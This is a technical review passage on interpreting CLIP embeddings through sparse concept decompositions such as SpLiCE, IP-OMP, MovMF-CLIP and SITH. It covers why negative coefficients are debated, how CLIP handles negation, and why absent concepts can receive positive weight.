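Suppose a picture shows a dog in a kitchen, and the caption words are "dog" and "kitchen". The distances in this table are invented for illustration.

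| Listed concept | Distance to "dog" | Distance to "kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.8 |
| stove | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| beach | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The measure ignores the signs of coefficients, so it treats a correct "not beach" as if the list had named a beach. When a list has positive coefficients on "dog" and "stove", the largest distance from a listed concept to its nearest caption word is 0.3, between "stove" and "kitchen". Adding "beach" with a coefficient of either −0.2 or +0.2 raises this to 0.7, the distance from "beach" to "dog", its nearest caption word.

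The distance can also be zero, the best possible score, when the explanation is misleading. If the caption words are "dog" and "beach" and the list is 0.5 dog − 0.3 beach, the distance is zero, but a reader who takes the minus sign to mean absence would conclude that the picture has no beach.

If a negative coefficient means that a concept is absent, negative coefficients should fall on concepts that are not in the image. In the ablation, Bhalla and colleagues found that this often happened, but the caption measure counted it as an error. Being right about absence is very easy, however, because only a few dozen of the 15,000 dictionary entries describe any one picture, so a word picked at random is almost certainly absent. A useful negative entry would name something a reader might have expected, such as a stove in a kitchen that has none. Most of the others are like describing Pittsburgh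 by its missing Statue of Liberty, which, as Subramanian and colleagues remark, nobody does.

Another weakness is that a single outlier can determine the score. A list of nine perfect words plus "beach" scores 0.7, and so does a list of ten words that are each 0.7 from the caption. Adding a concept can never reduce the distance from the list to the caption, though it may help to cover a caption word. Captions are also incomplete. "Macro shot" was a fair description of the photograph of the orange, but the caption did not mention it, so a caption-based score would count it as a stray word.

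A fairer test would score positive and negative concepts separately. It would compare the positive concepts with the caption, using an average distance so that one word could not determine the result. People could look at the picture and judge whether each negative concept is absent and whether its absence is worth mentioning. Scoring the positive concepts alone would also show whether allowing negative coefficients changes which positive concepts the lasso selects. In the two-dimensional example of the dog and the beach, "dog" is the only positive concept with or without the negative "beach" term.

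### Whether "minus tiger" means anything

Captions are only part of the case for banning negative coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues also ask what the opposite of "tiger" would be, and they quote a 2018 paper in which Bolei Zhou and colleagues say that negated concepts are harder to interpret than positive ones. That paper introduced Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which, according to *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025), writes the weights of each class in an image classifier as a non-negative sum of concept vectors. So Zhou and colleagues had also ruled out negative coefficients, in their case for class weights.

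Bhalla and colleagues tested whether CLIP represents opposites as negatives of each other, in which case their embeddings would have a cosine similarity of −1. They measured the similarity within each of 71 antonym pairs from MIT States, and between each dictionary entry and the same entry with "not" in front of it.

| Pair | Mean cosine, uncentred | Mean cosine, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and antonym | 0.72 | 0.14 |
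| Concept and "not" plus the concept | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The centred cosines are more informative, because all text embeddings share a large common component that raises the uncentred ones. After centring, antonyms are nearly at right angles and slightly more alike than unrelated words, whose cosine averages about zero. The standard deviation across the antonym pairs is 0.22. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the pairs have a negative cosine, and practically none are close to −1.

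Any two vectors a and b of length 1 can be written as a = s + u and b = s − u, where s = (a + b)/2 is the part they share and u = (a − b)/2 is the part in which they are opposite. s and u are orthogonal, and u accounts for (1 − cos)/2 of each vector's squared length, where cos is the cosine similarity of a and b. For the average antonym pair, u accounts for 43 percent and s for 57 percent. Subtracting "day" would move an embedding towards "night" along u, but it would also remove what "day" and "night" have in common. The second effect is slightly larger at the average cosine, so −day would point slightly away from "night".

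The "not" phrases are even further from being negatives. "Dog" and "not dog" have a cosine of 0.61, so they share about 81 percent of their squared length, and −dog has a cosine of −0.61 with "not dog". CLIP's text encoder therefore does not support reading a minus sign as an antonym or as "not".

Both tests, however, compare only text with text. They show where CLIP places certain words and phrases, but not whether subtracting a concept vector from an image embedding has a sensible effect. A negative coefficient could also have a meaning that needs no opposite, such as "less tiger-like than the average picture", just as people understand "below average rainfall" without a word for the opposite of rain. Testing that reading would require comparing images with and without tigers, or editing an embedding and seeing how a classifier's output changes.

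### What CLIP does with "not"

Later work confirms that CLIP handles negation badly, and helps explain the cosine of 0.87. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects and plotted the embeddings along the directions in which they varied most. CLIP's affirmative and negated captions overlapped. ConCLIP, a version that other researchers had trained further on negated captions, separated the two kinds, but it also moved the negated captions of different objects towards a single point, which obscured what each caption negated.

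CLIP's training does little to teach it negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) points out that few internet captions mention what a picture lacks. A training batch also rarely contains both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass", so a model can do well in training by matching only the content words. *HANCLIP* (2026) also attributes the problem to the training objective, which gives absent concepts no distinct structure. It proposes further training that places affirmed, negated and mixed descriptions in separate regions of a curved space.

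The word "not" still has a detectable effect on how a sentence is represented. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plotted sentence pairs such as "there is a woman" and its negation, and found the two sentences of each pair close together but distinguishable. Sammani and colleagues measured this more directly by training a linear classifier to tell 4,000 captions from versions negated by a language model, using the text encoder's internal state at the end of the caption. At the fourth layer, accuracy was at least 99 percent for all three CLIP models they tested.

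The 99 percent accuracy is compatible with a cosine near 0.9 because a small, consistent shift barely affects the cosine, but a classifier can detect it reliably. Accuracy was also higher in the middle layers than in the late ones, whereas SpLiCE uses the encoder's final output. The classifier might also have just detected words like "no" without the model using them.

To test whether the direction matters, Sammani and colleagues pushed the internal states of 900 short negated queries towards it at every layer, then searched 25,000 photographs for the best match to each. One query was for a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. A visual question-answering model then judged whether the top result fitted the query and lacked the excluded thing. With the largest of three such judges, the intervention raised the success rate from 44.9 to 54.3 percent. A version of CLIP trained further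 on 12 million examples of negation reached 53.1 percent with that judge, and did slightly better than the intervention with the two smaller ones.

The intervention is evidence that CLIP can use a general direction for negation. That direction is the same whether the query excludes a cashier or a dog, so it is quite different from −cashier or −dog. CLIP's trouble with the word "not" is therefore little evidence of what a negative coefficient means in a decomposition.

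*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) does subtract concepts. It begins by arguing that no single vector can represent "not a cat". Suppose a unit vector n gave every cat image a score of at most β and every other image a score of at least β + δ, where δ > 0. Take m non-cat images whose embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another. Their sum has length about √m, so their average score is at most about 1/√m, which approaches zero as m grows. Hence β + δ cannot be above zero.

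Because β can be negative, this is not the contradiction that Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues take it to be. If cat images have a cosine of at least 0.3 with the vector for "cat" and other images have at most 0.1, then with −cat the cat images have at most −0.3 and the others at least −0.1. In general, any vector that separates cats from other images also separates them when its sign is reversed. The argument does show that no vector can be clearly similar to every image without a cat. So −cat can rank images by how little they resemble cats, but it cannot describe what any of them shows.

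Their method for queries of the form "A but not N" in fact relies on subtraction. It embeds A and N separately, as e_a and e_n, and treats everything within an angle α of each as that concept's region. It then scores images by the direction at the centre of the region that is near A and outside N. With θ as the angle between e_a and e_n, this direction is

[sin(α + θ/2) e_a − sin(α − θ/2) e_n] / sin θ.

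The printed formula has a plus sign, but the pseudocode and the geometry both require a minus. If the two embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 and α corresponds to a cosine of 0.9, the result is 1.16 e_a − 0.21 e_n. Its cosine with N is 0.72, compared with 0.80 for e_a alone.

On photographs from MSCOCO, this raised the share of negated queries with a correct image among the top five from 47.9 to 55.1 percent, about the same as the 54.8 percent for affirmative queries. Subtraction may account for only part of the gain, because the adjusted query in the example is only about 7 degrees from e_a. Much of the gain could come from no longer embedding the excluded word as part of the query. Comparing these results with a search using e_a alone would separate the two effects.

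### IP-OMP, a method in which absence counts

*Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI* (Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal, 2023) takes the opposite approach to negative coefficients. It starts from Information Pursuit, an algorithm that works like twenty questions. At each step, the algorithm picks the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the prediction target, given the answers so far, and a "no" can be as useful as a "yes".

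*Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) shows how readable such an explanation can be. It explains a prediction through a series of questions and answers, such as "Wings? No.", that leads to the predicted class. The absence of wings is worth mentioning because it rules out some of the candidate classes. For the same reason, the absence of the Statue of Liberty would be worth mentioning to somebody deciding between Pittsburgh and New York.

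Choosing questions in this way is expensive, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for a simpler algorithm and found a connection with orthogonal matching pursuit. Let x be the embedding, d a concept vector, and Z a random vector with independent standard normal entries. The quantity to predict is the inner product of x with Z, and the answer to the question about d is the inner product of d with Z. These two quantities are jointly normal, and their correlation ρ is the cosine between x and d. The information that one provides about the other is

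I = −½ ln(1 − ρ²).

Because ρ is squared, its sign has no effect. A concept with a cosine of −0.5 and one with a cosine of +0.5 both provide 0.14 units of information, so in this framework there is no reason to prefer positive concepts.

After the first choice, the algorithm, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues call IP-OMP, removes from x and from every remaining concept the part that the chosen concepts already explain. It then selects the concept whose remainder has the largest absolute cosine with the remainder of x. Adding this concept reduces the squared error most once all the coefficients are refitted. IP-OMP differs from ordinary orthogonal matching pursuit only in dividing each inner product by the length of the concept's remainder. In simulations with random dictionaries, the two methods recovered the correct coefficients about equally often.

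To explain an image, IP-OMP runs on its CLIP embedding for a fixed number of steps, and a linear classifier is trained on the resulting coefficients. The dictionary consists of features that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, listed as important for each class in the dataset. One example represents a photograph of a tiger with nine concepts. "Black and white striped fur" and "prey animal" have positive coefficients, and "salty flavor" and "witch" have negative ones. "A Savannah" also has a positive coefficient although the picture does not show one, so absent concepts can still receive positive coefficients when negative ones are allowed.

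Chattopadhyay and colleagues interpret a coefficient's sign and size as the concept's relevance to the image, so that positive concepts fit the image and negative ones are absent from it. They justify this by CLIP's training, which pushes the similarity of matching images and texts towards 1 and that of mismatched ones towards −1. But that similarity is between the image and one text, while a coefficient also depends on the other concepts in the list. In the two-dimensional example, the image is neutral with respect to beaches, and IP-OMP would give "beach" its −0.75 only to correct for the overlap with "dog".

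A similar effect may explain "witch". Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe rescaling the embeddings to length 1 but do not mention centring them. Suppose every text vector is the sum of a common part m and a part of its own, so that "tiger" is m + u₁ and "witch" is m + u₂. If the image embedding contains little of m, adding "tiger" brings in too much of it, and subtracting any other word removes some: (m + u₁) − (m + u₂) = u₁ − u₂. An unrelated word works well because subtracting it removes little of u₁. SpLiCE's centring removes m beforehand, which would also help explain why negative coefficients improved its reconstructions so little. Running IP-OMP with and without centring would test this explanation.

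The negative coefficients do have a clear role in the classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed that its weights for the predicted class tended to have the same signs as the coefficients, so negative coefficients tended to raise that class's score. For example, a coefficient of −0.1 on "witch" and a weight of −2 would add 0.2 to the score for "tiger". Since the classifier's only input is the list of coefficients, leaving out the negative ones would misrepresent how it reached its prediction. Including them makes the explanation more faithful to the classifier, but does not show that CLIP itself uses the absence of witches.

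Signed lists also depend on accurate concept vectors. Liang, Michielssen and Fattahi (2025), in *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement*, consider an ideal case in which the true concept vectors are at right angles to each other and the input is an exact sum of k of them, each with a coefficient of size at least γ. They prove that moving each vector by no more than a small distance ε can raise the expected squared error of IP-OMP by at least 0.405(k − 1)ε²γ². With ten equal coefficients, an input of length 1 and ε = 0.2, this minimum increase is only about 1.5 percent of the input's squared length. In practice the vectors seem to matter more. Liang and colleagues' own method, which lets the vectors move slightly during training, was more accurate than IP-OMP on four of five image benchmarks. Some of IP-OMP's errors may therefore come from imprecise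 word vectors, whatever the signs of the coefficients.

### What people preferred

Bhalla and colleagues also ran a user study with twenty ImageNet images. Participants saw six concepts per image, rated the explanations on five-point scales, and preferred SpLiCE to the other concept methods tested. These ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They are better evidence of it than the caption distance, because a person looking at the picture can accept a fitting word that the caption left out.

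These results are weak evidence about negative coefficients, because the methods differed in more than sign. SpLiCE and IP-OMP, for example, differ in at least three other ways. Their dictionaries come from different sources, only SpLiCE centres the embeddings, and SpLiCE's lasso shrinks the coefficients while IP-OMP refits them. IP-OMP gave "originated in Sussex, England" a large coefficient for a picture of an aircraft carrier, and a participant would presumably have rated that entry poorly whether its coefficient was positive or negative.

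The wording of a negative entry could matter as much as the entry itself. If "witch" has a negative coefficient for a photograph of a tiger, listing it as "witch" looks like a mistake, and "not a witch" looks true but pointless. "Less witch-like than most pictures" is closer to what a centred decomposition could support. To isolate the effect of negative coefficients, a study would show people SpLiCE lists with and without them, keeping the dictionary, centring and number of concepts the same. It would also try more than one wording for the negative entries.

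## Positive weight on concepts that are not in the input

Even when a list contains only positive coefficients, some of its concepts may be missing from the picture. An absent concept is arguably more misleading with a positive coefficient than with a negative one, because the reader has no minus sign as a warning. SpLiCE's lists contain such concepts even though the method doesn't allow negative coefficients.

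Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, measured how much the ban on negative coefficients helps. They scored concept lists by one minus the Hausdorff distance to human captions (higher is better). SpLiCE scored 0.655 and a version with negative coefficients scored 0.635, so the ban improves the match by only 0.02.

### Dolls, roofs and orchards

Bhalla and colleagues averaged SpLiCE's coefficients over the photographs in several ImageNet classes. For the class "kimono", the seventh most prominent concept was "doll", although all the photographs showed real people. Bhalla and colleagues suspected a bias in CLIP's representations or in CLIP's training captions for people in kimonos, but tested neither explanation.

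In a stranger example from Yu and colleagues, the SpLiCE list for a photograph of a person holding a laptop is "protester" (0.061), "rooftop" (0.041), "chimney" (0.038), "hvac" (0.033) and "roofing" (0.030). They call such terms irrelevant. Four of the five words relate to roofs or building equipment, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The embedding probably has a component in a direction that these four words share. A roof in the background would be enough to explain this component, but Yu and colleagues do not investigate where it comes from.

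The third example comes from *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, in which Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) applied SpLiCE to location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. GeoCLIP learned its vectors from geotagged Flickr photographs and SatCLIP from satellite images. Using a dictionary of about 200 geographical nouns, SpLiCE described GeoCLIP's embeddings of the Sahara with "desert" and "wadi" (a dry river valley), and SatCLIP's with "orchard" and "butte". The Sahara has some buttes, which are steep, flat-topped hills, so "orchard" is the clearer mistake.

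Some words that look like mistakes do match what is in the images. The list for monarch butterflies included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of those images contain purple flowers. The list for "face powder" included "benefit", a cosmetics brand shown in the pictures. However, a class average doesn't show whether "lilac flowers" also had a positive coefficient for the monarch images without purple flowers.

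A concept that is not in the input can receive positive weight for at least three reasons. The solver may use it to correct for other words, the model itself may associate it with the input, or the dictionary may lack a better word.

### Words that correct for other words

SpLiCE's solver knows nothing about what a picture contains. It adds a word if the word's vector has a large enough inner product with the residual. At the lasso's solution, the coefficient of each listed concept i is

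wᵢ = cᵢ·z − λ − Σ wⱼ(cᵢ·cⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other concepts in the list. The term cᵢ·z is the concept's own match with the embedding, and the sum is the part of that match that other concepts already supply. If the concept points away from the others, the sum is negative and the coefficient goes up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image has a cosine of 0.5 with "laptop" and 0.1 with "chimney", that the two words have a cosine of −0.5 with each other, and that the penalty λ is 0.2. On its own, "chimney" would stay out of the list because 0.1 is below the penalty. But adding "laptop" at 0.3 moves the sum away from "chimney", which raises the inner product of "chimney" with the residual to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is above the penalty, so the solver adds "chimney", and the final list is 0.33 laptop + 0.07 chimney. "Chimney" offsets a side effect of "laptop", much as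 −0.75 beach did for "dog" in the signed example.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, analyse how much overlaps of this kind matter in practice. They define the effective interference between concepts i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρ is the cosine between the two concept vectors, π is the share of inputs on which both have non-zero coefficients, and M is the average product of their coefficients on those inputs. Two concepts with a high cosine do not interfere if they never have non-zero coefficients on the same input. The definition of Iᵢⱼ comes from expanding the average squared length of the reconstruction, which equals the sum of the concepts' individual contributions plus 2Iᵢⱼ for each pair.

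Costa and Tolooshams measured these cross-terms in sparse autoencoders trained on the internal states of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The autoencoders had 16,384 concepts, with about 40 active at a time. In the standard design, where the encoder and decoder have separate weights, positive and negative cross-terms together amounted to 40 to 50 percent of the reconstruction's squared length. The two kinds partly cancel, so the net figure was 15 to 25 percent. During training, the interference fell from its peak while the overlap across the whole dictionary rose, which suggests that training mainly separated the concepts that were active together.

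A coefficient in such a list depends heavily on the other concepts in the list. This dependence may be a bigger problem for SpLiCE, since its word vectors are fixed and cannot move apart when they often occur together, but Costa and Tolooshams studied only learned dictionaries. They also did not check whether any concept was present in the input, and they warn that interference alone does not show whether a concept is meaningful. Their analysis shows that corrections between concepts are large enough to matter, but not that these corrections put "chimney" in the list for the laptop.

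### Associations in the model

A concept can also have a high cosine with the embedding in its own right, because the model has learned to associate it with what the image shows. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) tests this with parts of objects, such as a bird's tail or a building's arches. It compares CLIP's similarity score for the part's name across three groups of images: a class that normally has the part, with the part visible; the same class without the part; and another class that lacks it.

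| Dataset | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The score depended heavily on the class and almost not at all on whether the part was visible. Images without the part had the higher average score in 40 to 50 percent of the comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. So a bird whose tail is outside the frame gets about the same score for "tail" as one whose tail is in view. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that images without the part are more often close-ups, which tend to raise the score. This could hide a real effect of visibility, but it would not explain the gap between classes.

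An object's context, like its class, can lead to positive weight on a concept that is not in the input. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines concept vectors made by training a classifier to separate images with a concept from images without it. It shows false positives that suggest the vector for "building" responds to sky, and the vector for "car" to roads and buildings.

This explanation plausibly fits "doll." If many of the kimonos in CLIP's training captions were on dolls, CLIP could have placed kimonos near "doll" even when a person was wearing them. The two biases that Bhalla and colleagues suspected would then be a single bias that CLIP's representation acquired from the captions.

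### Missing and misplaced words

When the dictionary has no entry for a concept, the solver approximates it by combining nearby entries. Bhalla and colleagues report that SpLiCE describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The dictionary has no three-word phrases, so it cannot include "curly-coated retriever". Although "poodle" is an absent concept, the three entries together describe a black retriever with a poodle's coat, which is what the breed looks like. Counting "poodle" as an error would penalise the best description the vocabulary allows.

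"Desert" appears in GeoCLIP's list, so it must have been in the dictionary. The orchards in the Sahara are therefore not explained by a missing word, but the vector for "desert" may have been misplaced for SatCLIP. GeoCLIP was trained against CLIP's image encoder, so Betti and colleagues could use the matching text encoder unchanged. SatCLIP had no text encoder, so they adapted one to its fixed location vectors, using 10.5 million satellite and aerial images with machine-written captions. If this step placed "orchard" too close to arid land, the error comes from the alignment and is not evidence about SatCLIP.

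### Telling the causes apart

The quickest check is to compute the absent concept's cosine with the embedding, which does not depend on the rest of the list. If the cosine is below the penalty, as it is for "chimney" in the invented example, the word has positive weight only because of the other words in the list. If it is high, the model may associate the word with the input, or the word may be substituting for a better one. Four further tests can distinguish these possibilities.

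| Test | Correction for other words | Association in the model | Missing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a better word to the dictionary | The absent word may stay, or another unrelated word may replace it | Its cosine with the embedding stays high, even if its coefficient falls | The better word replaces it |
| Raise the sparsity penalty | It tends to drop out early | It tends to stay | It tends to stay |
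| Edit the input | It can vanish when an unrelated object is removed | It weakens when the associated object is removed | It weakens when the unnamed object is removed |
| Ban the word, solve again and compare predictions | Little changes | Predictions that rely on the association change | Predictions about the unnamed object change |

In the invented example, "chimney" leaves the list once the penalty exceeds 0.23, while "laptop" stays until 0.5. Lowering the penalty to 0.1 raises the coefficient of "chimney" from 0.07 to 0.27. A word whose coefficient grows this quickly as the penalty falls is probably a correction. None of the tests is decisive alone, because overlaps affect every coefficient. For instance, adding "woman in kimono" to the dictionary might remove "doll" from the list only because the new phrase's vector also points partly towards "doll", so the association would still be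 present as part of the new entry.

The last test requires refitting the other coefficients after deleting a word. If the word was a correction, deleting it without refitting would bring back the side effect it cancelled, so predictions could change even though the word means nothing. The test should also exclude close synonyms, since "figurine" might otherwise replace "doll".

Researchers have run parts of these tests, but not on the absent concepts. Bhalla and colleagues added the ImageNet class names to their dictionary and measured accuracy, but did not report whether stray words disappeared. Betti and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 and about 200 nouns and found that the smaller one produced lists that fit the geography better. But the smaller dictionary contained only geographical words, so it could not produce any others. They lowered the penalty for SatCLIP from 0.25 to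 0.175 at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dictionary.

Kazmierczak and colleagues came closest to editing the input by comparing different photographs with and without a part. Painting over the tail in a single photograph would avoid the problem with close-ups. Bhalla and colleagues deleted concepts and observed the predictions, but the deleted words, such as "glasses" and "forest", described things that many of the pictures contained. The causes of the positive weights on "doll", "chimney" and "orchard" therefore remain unknown.

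### How often it happens

Bhalla et al., Yu et al. and Betti et al. give examples of absent concepts, but none of them uses object labels to count how many of the listed words name something missing from the input.

In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) measured the reverse error, where a concept is present but its word has a coefficient of zero. They ran SpLiCE on 3,982 photographs from THINGS, a collection of object pictures, and checked 174 words, many of them general properties such as "edible" or "electronic". A multimodal language model had labelled each object's properties. On average, a word had a coefficient of zero in 92.7 percent of the images that had the property, and 41 of the 174 words had a coefficient of zero in all of them.

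Many of these omissions are harmless. For an image of a tiger, the list included "tiger", "snowy", "threatened" and "wildlife" but not "animal". The formula for the lasso's coefficients gives "animal" no weight because "tiger" already accounts for most of the image's match with it, and the penalty removes the rest. A reader can infer "animal" from "tiger", but a search for images with a positive coefficient on "animal" would miss this one.

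Zhou and Gerych's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a word is active when the property is absent. They report an AUROC of 0.536, which is the probability that a random image with the property gets a higher coefficient than a random image without it, counting ties as half. Let p be the share of images with the property in which the word is active, and f the same share for images without the property. Since nearly all the coefficients are zero, the AUROC is about ½ + (p − f)/2. With p = 0.073, f is about 0.1 percent, or at most about 0.3 percent given the rounding in the published figures.

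A low rate of wrong activations per word is weak evidence that a list is trustworthy. SpLiCE used an average of 13.5 words per image from a vocabulary of 10,000, so the average word is active in only 0.135 percent of images. If each of the 10,000 words were wrongly active in 0.1 percent of images, an average list would contain ten words for things that are not in the image. Readers need to know what share of the words in a list are wrong in this way, which is easy to measure for common objects. MSCOCO labels 80 kinds of object, so one could take every listed word that names one of them and count how often the object is missing from the image.

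### Implausible and still faithful

A concept that is absent from the input makes a list less plausible, but the list can still be faithful. If CLIP has placed a kimono portrait near "doll", the word accurately describes part of the representation, and a CLIP-based search for "doll" would rank such portraits too high. Deleting the word would make the list more plausible but less faithful, and would hide the bias from anyone auditing the model.

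A word that only corrects for other words is faithful in a much weaker sense. It brings the sum closer to the embedding, but the model might not associate it with the input at all, and another solver might use a different word for the same purpose. "Poodle" is in between, because the retriever does resemble a poodle in one respect, but the reader cannot tell from the list which respect that is.

Kazmierczak and colleagues write that absent concepts undermine the faithfulness of explanations, but they mean faithfulness to the content of the image, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They study concept bottlenecks, which are classifiers whose only inputs are concept scores. If such a classifier receives a high score for "tail", an explanation that mentions the tail is faithful to the classifier even when the tail is out of view.

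Their remedy therefore changes the classifier as well as its explanation. It replaces CLIP's score with one that gives more weight to components of the image encoder whose activity overlaps with a concept's labelled location. The AUROC for telling whether an object part was visible rose only modestly, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. The bottleneck's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets, so it had relied little on the information that the new score removed.

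### MovMF-CLIP: clusters in place of sums

Yu and colleagues' method, MovMF-CLIP, does not use the solver. It rescales CLIP's embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, then sets each one to length 1, which gives a point u on a sphere. It models these points as a mixture of 500 clusters, each a von Mises–Fisher distribution. Cluster k has a centre μₖ, a concentration κₖ that measures how tightly its points gather, and a share πₖ of the data. Its density is proportional to exp(κₖ μₖ·u). A standard algorithm fits the mixture by alternately assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters.

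An image's coefficients are the probabilities that it belongs to each cluster, so they are never negative and add up to 1. Each cluster is labelled with its most frequent keywords. The laptop photograph gets 99.66 percent for a cluster labelled "laptop, computer, table, people, man", which doesn't mention roofs. The method compares how well each cluster explains the whole embedding, so it never adds one merely to fit what the others have left over.

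The percentages do not measure how much of the picture each concept accounts for. Suppose two equally common clusters both have a concentration of 250, so that in 512 dimensions their members have an average cosine of about 0.41 with their cluster's centre. If an image's cosine with the first centre is only 0.02 higher than with the second, the odds in favour of the first cluster are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The first cluster then gets over 99 percent, even though the image is almost as close to the second centre.

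An explanation can also include concepts absent from the image, because an image receives all the keywords of its cluster. For a street scene with a bus, MovMF-CLIP gives 34.5 percent to a cluster labelled "street, sign, scissors".

The main evidence for the method is its caption score of 0.673 with ten keywords per cluster, against SpLiCE's 0.655. The method is also about 13 times faster than SpLiCE, at 9.8 milliseconds per image. With five keywords per cluster its score falls to 0.657, and with three it falls to 0.644, below SpLiCE's. Extra keywords can raise the score only by covering more of the caption, so the rise from 0.644 to 0.673 means that added coverage raised the score more than stray words lowered it. The score is therefore a poor test of whether a method leaves out concepts that are not in the image.

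Yu and colleagues also fitted the mixture and computed the score on the same MSCOCO validation data. With about 5,000 images and 500 clusters, a cluster has ten images on average, so an image's keywords may partly come from its own caption. A fairer comparison would fit the clusters on one set of images, compute the score on another, and use the same number of words for both methods.

Beyond captions, Yu and colleagues removed the direction of a cat cluster from an image's embedding and used an image generator to turn the result back into a picture. The cat disappeared, and strengthening the direction made it more prominent. This is a real intervention, but it is only one example, and the concept was present in the image. They do not report how often predictions stay the same when cluster centres replace the embedding. In a test that repeatedly turned embeddings into pictures and back, replacing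 them with weighted cluster centres preserved the original better from the third round on. It did slightly worse in the first round, so the replacement evidently discards some detail.

If the laptop photograph's embedding does have a component that the roof words share, SpLiCE's list includes that component, though clumsily, while MovMF-CLIP's more sensible list omits it.

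## SITH: trading reconstruction for a more coherent list of concepts

MovMF-CLIP produces sensible lists that may omit part of an embedding, and its users cannot set how much it omits. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), the method in *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), lets users adjust how much reconstruction they give up for a more coherent list. It builds each list one concept at a time and favours concepts that resemble those already chosen. Each list explains a direction in the weights of CLIP's image encoder instead of the embedding of one image, so users cannot check it against a single image.

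### Directions in a head's weights

The image encoder is a vision transformer. It cuts an image into patches, represents each patch by a vector called a token, and adds one extra token that collects a summary of the image. Each layer adds its results to the tokens, and a final matrix projects the summary token into the space that CLIP shares with text. Part of each layer's work is done by attention heads, which move information between tokens. If the rows of X are the tokens, a head adds

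A X W_VO.

The attention matrix A determines which tokens send information to which others, and the value-output matrix W_VO determines what they send. A changes with the image, but W_VO is fixed after training, so researchers can analyse it without running any images through the model.

Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_VO = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

All the u and v vectors have length 1. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. The numbers σ are positive and sorted by size. For a token x, part i contributes σᵢ(x·uᵢ)vᵢ. The head measures how much of the reading direction uᵢ the token contains and writes a proportional amount of the writing direction vᵢ. Gentile and colleagues studied the last four layers of a 24-layer OpenCLIP model. Each layer has 16 heads with 64 writing directions each, for a total of 4,096 directions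 to explain.

To compare a writing direction with words, SITH projects it into CLIP's shared space and centres it as SpLiCE centres an image embedding. SITH is described as data-free, although the average it subtracts comes from the images of CC12M, a large captioned dataset. Its dictionary is ConceptNet 5.5, a general-knowledge database with 1.35 million words and phrases.

### Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit

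SITH starts from non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit. Let v̂ be the projected direction, γⱼ the vector of concept j, S the set of chosen concepts, and r the residual, which initially equals v̂. Each step adds the concept with the largest r·γⱼ to S, refits all the coefficients while keeping them non-negative, and updates r. The algorithm stops after choosing K concepts or when the residual is small enough. Unlike the lasso in SpLiCE, it has no penalty that shrinks the coefficients.

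The refitting tends to make the lists varied because it leaves the residual at right angles to every concept with a positive coefficient. If a candidate has a cosine of s with one of those concepts, its inner product with the residual can be at most √(1 − s²) times the residual's length. For a near-synonym with s = 0.9, the limit is 0.44 times that length. The algorithm therefore tends to pass over near-synonyms and pick unrelated concepts, which is efficient for reconstruction but can make the list hard to read.

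### The coherence term

Gentile and colleagues change only the rule for choosing the next concept. Their algorithm, COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), picks the concept with the highest value of

score(j) = r·γⱼ + (λ/|S|) Σ γⱼ·γᵢ,

where the sum runs over the chosen concepts i in S and |S| is their number. The second term is λ times the candidate's average similarity to the concepts already in the list. It is zero for the first choice, and with λ = 0 the algorithm is plain pursuit again.

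The second term does not depend on v̂, so it can favour a concept that explains little of the direction. Gentile and colleagues' own example of a direction that needs two concepts is "a red apple", which a search for the single most similar word might reduce to "red" or "apple". Suppose, with invented numbers, that v̂ has a cosine of 0.40 with "red", 0.38 with "scarlet" and 0.29 with "apple". All methods choose "red" first, and these are the candidates for second place:

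| Candidate | Inner product with the residual | Cosine with "red" | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| apple | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Plain pursuit and COMP at λ = 0.2 both select "apple", giving a list whose cosine with v̂ is 0.47. At λ = 0.3, COMP selects "scarlet" instead, and the cosine falls to 0.42. The list is more coherent but no longer includes "apple", which is the mistake that pursuit was meant to prevent.

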